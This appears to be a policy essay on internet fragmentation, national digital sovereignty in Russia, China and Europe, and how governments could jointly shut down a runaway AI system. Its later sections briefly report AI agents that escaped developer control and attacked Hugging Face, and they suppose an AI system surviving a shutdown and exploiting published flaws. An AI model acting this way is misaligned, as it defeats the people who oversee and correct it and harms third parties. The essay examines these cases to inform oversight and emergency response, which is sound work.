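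Others think the controls themselves split the internet. Epifanova (2020), in *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"*, expected Russia's rules to speed up fragmentation and make the country more reliant on Chinese technology, though she thought they would be extremely difficult to implement in full. Tech Policy Press' *How the internet can survive an era of rivalry and fragmentation* says that compatible protocols are useful only if governments and companies keep cooperating. But at a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation (PNIF)*, some speakers argued that measures to assert sovereignty need not cause harmful fragmentation.

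The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which losses count. Mueller is right that the protocols have survived, but they can survive a serious loss of shared services. One can also accept his point without accepting his remedy, a form of self-government by internet users that Hill calls utopian in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*. By 2020 Mueller was less confident and warned that conflict between the United States and China could eventually produce a truly fragmented world.

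### Measuring dependence

In *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024), Akiwate, Habib and colleagues measured which companies the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries relied on in May 2023. They calculated a centralisation score by squaring each provider's share of a country's sites, adding the squares, and subtracting one divided by the number of sites. A score near zero means the sites are spread among many providers.

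In Thailand one company hosted 60% of the sites, which by itself adds 0.36 to the score. American competition officials treat anything above 0.18 on a very similar scale as highly concentrated. In Iran no company hosted more than 14%, so its total score must be below 0.14. American sanctions and Iran's own controls probably keep out the large foreign firms that dominate elsewhere, so the low score doesn't mean Iran's internet is open.

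The researchers also measured how regional each provider is. Their formula amounts to dividing a provider's average share across all countries by its highest share in any one country, then subtracting the result from one. A company that hosts 40% of sites in one country and none in nine others scores 0.9, while one that hosts 40% in all ten scores zero. Many former Soviet countries depended heavily on Russian providers, which gives Russia some hubs of its own.

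A single round of measurements can show who depends on whom, but not whether coercion drove anyone away. Better data may be slow to come because, according to *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025), researchers lack agreed measures of a country's digital sovereignty.

### Russia

Russia began pressing online services to use servers in the country years before Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings. In 2014 its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, advised companies to use Russian hosting, and since 2015 services have had to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026).

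Fear of American power was still part of the motive. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, says several events strengthened Moscow's resolve, including Edward Snowden's revelations of American surveillance in 2013 and the sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. ICANN (2021) noted that the official explanation of the "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019, cited the "aggressive nature" of the 2018 American cyber strategy.

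The law gave Roskomnadzor central control over the network and created a national domain name system. The Internet Society's *Russia's National DNS* explains that this system replicates the global one, and that the stated aim was to protect Russia from being disconnected from the root. As long as the copy matches the original, a name leads to the same website in Moscow and Madrid. But Russia could edit its copy, and the two systems would then diverge.

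The law also requires Russia to practise isolating its network at least once a year. Meduza's *Russia’s federal censorship agency plans routine tests* (2024) counted at least three such drills, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. In December 2024 the authorities cut off three regions in the North Caucasus from foreign services, and the disruption in Dagestan lasted almost 24 hours, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’*. Internet Society's *Russia Disconnects Several Regions From the Global Internet* (2024) reports that local apps failed as well as foreign ones. Some Russian services therefore probably still depended on something abroad. The next month, Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) judged that Russia had not yet built a fully domestic internet.

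By October 2026, more than 99% of DNS traffic stayed inside Russia, up from 90% in 2025, according to the head of the Moscow exchange point MSK-IX, as reported in *Более 99% DNS-трафика в 2026 году замкнулось внутри России* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. The share going abroad therefore fell at least tenfold in a year. These figures measure where DNS queries are answered, not whether the answers differ from those elsewhere, but they suggest that a foreign attempt to cut Russia off from the DNS would achieve even less now than in 2022.

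This independence has given Russia a new weakness. In autumn 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres of the internet company Yandex in three regions and knocked out almost half its infrastructure. Yandex had only six publicly known data centres, and two of those hit housed all three of its supercomputers. Ukraine had moved important servers and data abroad after the 2022 invasion, which the Carnegie Endowment cites as one reason why Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres did less damage.

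The same concentration would make it easier for Russia to stop an AI system on its own territory, and harder for anyone else to stop one there. A foreign government that might once have called Amazon or Microsoft would need Moscow's help instead.

Russia has also used the controls for purposes unrelated to a foreign cut-off. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) finds that deliberate shutdowns rose sharply from 2021, and faster still after the invasion of Ukraine. It argues that Russia could expand censorship so quickly because it had replaced a fairly decentralised system with central equipment for monitoring and filtering traffic.

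Much of the disruption has fallen on ordinary users and state companies. During Russia's 2026 shutdowns, people went back to cash and paper maps, and even pro-war reporters and regional governors objected, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026). By October some state firms were returning to landlines, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026).

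### China

China built the Great Firewall well before the United States tried to cut off Chinese technology companies, so American coercion cannot explain it. The government wanted to control information and favour domestic companies. Mueller describes China as a leader for some twenty years in aligning the internet with national borders, with a protected market that still welcomed foreign capital and firms such as Apple and Microsoft.

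Coercion better explains some of what followed. After Washington restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, Google stopped supplying some of its software for new Huawei phones, and in August Huawei launched its own operating system. Mueller predicted in 2020 that restrictions on chips would push China towards self-sufficiency and waste an American advantage.

The spending figures only partly fit that prediction. China set up its first national chip fund, with about 139 billion yuan, in 2014, before the main American restrictions. The third fund, set up in 2024, had 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times as much. American pressure probably made an existing policy more urgent and easier to justify.

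China has nevertheless stayed in the shared system of addresses and routes. Its networks adopted RPKI records on a large scale in 2026, which tied them more closely to a registry in Australia while the country was trying to replace American chips. A government can evidently want domestic suppliers and still want networks elsewhere to accept its routes.

### Europe

Before 2025, Europeans could reasonably think an American cut-off was unlikely. Tamim (2024) argued in *The GDPR and DMA Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Weaponized Interdependence in the EU* that a foreign state would threaten the EU in this way only if that state's companies dominated the market and its relations with Europe were strained. American companies ran 15 of the 19 largest online services in the EU, but relations with Washington seemed stable, so Tamim rated the danger low.

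The sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in 2025 made that judgement look much less reliable. Governments then moved some contracts. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025, and expected to save about €15 million in licence fees the following year. But it had committed to the change by April 2024, before the sanctions.

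Also in October 2025, the European Commission opened a tender for "sovereign" cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. That averages at most €30 million a year, about 0.05% of Europe's cloud market in 2024, which Synergy Research Group estimated at €61 billion. The firm found that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, then held steady into 2025. Public contracts on this scale could help a few companies grow, but they would not change the European market as a whole.

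American firms are also selling cloud services meant to reduce customers' dependence on the United States. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 as part of a planned €7.8 billion investment in Germany. Amazon says that European staff will run it separately from the rest of its cloud. Its owner is still an American company, so moving data there may not take it out of American jurisdiction.

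The EU also has its own public DNS resolver, DNS4EU. The Commission proposed it in 2020, and it opened to the public in June 2025. It gives Europeans an alternative to Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers but uses the same root zone, so people who switch to it keep using the same system of domain names.

Europe can also respond to dependence by regulating the companies it depends on. Mueller notes that many American firms adopted European data protection rules worldwide to keep their European customers. In that case, a claim of sovereignty made practices more uniform.

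### What happened with payment systems

Payments are a useful comparison because coercion there has been stronger and lasted longer. If cutting people off reliably drove them to build working alternatives, SWIFT should have serious rivals by now.

The largest candidate is China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015. The People's Bank of China reported that CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 8.2 million transactions in 2024. That is about 33,000 per working day, while SWIFT carries more than 40 million messages a day. The counts are not directly comparable, because one payment can require several messages and many SWIFT messages concern securities. CIPS also settles payments, which SWIFT does not, and many banks still use SWIFT to send their CIPS instructions.

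The timing of growth in CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, doesn't clearly show that coercion drove it. In 2022 Western governments had several large Russian banks removed from SWIFT, which gave other countries a strong warning. The value passing through CIPS grew 2.2-fold between 2021 and 2024, but it had already tripled between 2018 and 2021, as China promoted its currency for trade.

Russia's System for Transfer of Financial Messages is more closely linked to a threat. Its central bank began building it in 2014, when Western politicians were discussing cutting Russia off from SWIFT over Crimea. In 2020 it carried about 13 million messages, compared with SWIFT's 9.5 billion. It was good enough to keep domestic banking going. Since October 2023, Russian banks have had to use Russian systems for messages within the country. The system has been much less useful abroad, partly because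 foreign banks fear sanctions for joining.

France, Germany and Britain had a strong reason to avoid American pressure when they created INSTEX in January 2019 to support trade with Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. European rules allowed companies to use the new channel, but a substitute for SWIFT was little help to them because they still risked losing their American business if the United States punished them in other ways.

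These cases suggest that countries readily build domestic backups when coerced, but need willing partners to build international substitutes. An AI emergency order might similarly lead a country to build a national cloud within a few years without replacing the global cloud market.

### Telling cause from pretext

If researchers attributed every new control after a cut-off to coercion, they would include controls that were already planned. They could instead compare countries that faced coercion with similar countries that did not. Suppose the share of websites on domestic hosting rose from 50% to 70% in the first group and from 50% to 62% in the second. Only 8 points of the first group's 20-point rise would be associated with coercion.

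Even this comparison could mislead. States tend to coerce governments they already distrust, and those governments may have been planning to leave anyway. Governments that were not coerced may also react to coercion elsewhere. Nobody sanctioned Schleswig-Holstein, for example, but its officials could read about the criminal court's prosecutor losing his email. If such governments also start to leave, the comparison will understate the effect of coercion.

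Researchers can learn more from whether what a government builds fits the danger than from its speeches, since a minister can cite foreign aggression for almost any policy. A national copy of the DNS root protects against losing the root, but blocking Facebook does not. Ukraine feared physical attack and spread its data across borders, while Russia kept data within reach of its police. Budgets and signed contracts from before and after a specific threat are also better evidence than speeches.

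On the present evidence, coercion has mostly sped up plans that governments already had. INSTEX, which was a response to a particular American policy, is an exception, as is the criminal court's move to German software. The effect seems strongest where leaving is easy. An institution can change its email provider in months, but replacing advanced chips takes many years, and a separate root would bring a country little benefit.

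Shutting down the shared root, which states are least likely to abandon, would do little against an AI system in an emergency. Controlling cloud firms and hosted models would be more useful, but customers can leave those more easily. If they move to a local company, Washington loses jurisdiction to their own government. That government can still have the machines stopped, though an international response then needs one more government to agree.

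### Making emergency use less divisive

An order should identify particular accounts, models or machines by what they are doing, not by the nationality of their users. The American directive of June 2026 instead barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Even a narrow order may alarm people it doesn't target. Staff at the International Criminal Court worried about their own access after its prosecutor lost one account. Published criteria for choosing targets might reassure people in that position more than a promise of restraint.

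Governments should also publish their evidence, because foreign customers would otherwise have to trust a government that might have commercial reasons to harm their supplier. Publication may sometimes have to wait, since a full description of a flaw could help attackers or an AI system exploit it. In those cases, officials could show the technical details to other countries' experts in confidence, then publish them once companies have fixed the flaw.

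A time limit keeps an emergency power from becoming permanent. But an order that lapsed automatically could reconnect an AI system that had survived. At the deadline, officials should therefore have to decide again using new evidence, and end the restriction if they cannot justify it. Russia's drills rehearse disconnecting from the global network. Reconnecting is harder, and officials would need to practise it too, including who checks each machine and in what order services return.

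Shared decisions could reduce both misuse and mistakes. Suppose three national AI institutes assess the evidence independently, and each would confirm 10% of false alarms and 80% of real emergencies in time. If any two have to agree, they would act on 2.8% of false alarms and 89.6% of real emergencies, both better than a single institute would manage. If all three have to agree, they would act on only 0.1% of false alarms, but also on only 51% of real emergencies.

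The calculation assumes that the institutes make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if all three rely on the same developer's account of what happened. Each institute would need its own access to the evidence, which companies and governments may be reluctant to give.

### Who would raise the alarm

An international response requires countries to agree on when a national problem becomes an international one. Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes eight criteria, applied in order. Officials use the first two to confirm that AI helped cause the incident and that the incident is not an excluded matter such as military use. They then look for a few triggers that justify immediate escalation, including stolen model weights, loss of developer control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

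If none of these is present, they consider whether the event is part of a wider pattern, how severe the harm is, and whether countries need to cooperate to contain it. They also consider irreversible harm that crosses borders and near misses that expose a danger to others. A near miss would lead to an alert even if nobody was harmed.

The immediate triggers are sensible because waiting for proof of harm could make the response too late to work. A developer that discovers its weights were stolen may never see what the thief does with them. But the taskforce acknowledges that triggers fail if nobody has the necessary information. OpenAI's agents would have met the test for loss of developer control in July 2026, yet OpenAI took days to realise that they had attacked Hugging Face.

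Some existing legal tests would also be hard to apply quickly. The taskforce points to the EU's definition of a serious incident, which can require officials to decide whether someone has infringed laws protecting fundamental rights. The taskforce suggests replacing such questions with measurable signs chosen beforehand.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends drafting agreements that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis. Its template is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Negotiators had a draft ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase down another group of industrial gases. An AI agreement could be divided into parts, so that states could adopt rules for sharing evidence without accepting limits on their own models.

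No such agreement exists, they argue, because the United States sees little reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China will not accept outside inspection of confidential weights and training. They expect cooperation to become easier if a crisis harms all the major powers, has a clear cause and falls within the remit of existing institutions. COVID-19 did enormous harm everywhere, but governments argued about its origin and pursued their own interests. A runaway AI of unknown origin could easily cause similar disputes.

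Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using teams of experts from allied countries' AI institutes for the immediate response. This is probably the quickest arrangement to set up, since the institutes already have working relationships. But it would leave out China, whose help Smith and colleagues' players wanted against both a rogue AI and a terrorist attack. An allied team could confirm that an AI system was dangerous and still fail to persuade the Chinese government.

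### Contact between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments showed that they could discuss AI risks, but they did not create a procedure for responding to an AI system spreading through both countries.

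Wilkinson and colleagues propose private emergency channels modelled on the line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. They think open multilateral talks are too slow for an emergency but useful beforehand for agreeing on terms and limits. Each side could use the channel to tell the other that a shutdown was aimed at an AI system and was not the start of a military attack.

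A hotline helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical experts who already knew one another might be more likely to answer, but they could not authorise a shutdown. Each side might also suspect the other of using a warning to learn about its defences or to delay its AI companies.

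A more basic objection is that a standing arrangement invites misuse. Officials who have a tested way to isolate networks may start using it in response to protests, or in disputes over copyright or trade. Russia's central controls, which it justified partly as protection from foreign threats, are a warning. In two of the American exercises, players considered putting shutdown switches in many connected products and discussed concerns about security and civil rights. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to activate automatically under defined conditions, with court limits and strict transparency. However, an attacker might imitate those conditions to cause a shutdown.

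Governments would still be tempted to use this power even if they refused to plan for it. The American government did not need a purpose-built procedure to issue its directive of June 2026. A standing body could be safer if it could only examine evidence and publish its findings, while each government kept the authority to issue orders on its own territory. No country could then use the body to shut down another's networks, but a government that rejected the findings could leave copies of the AI running on its territory.
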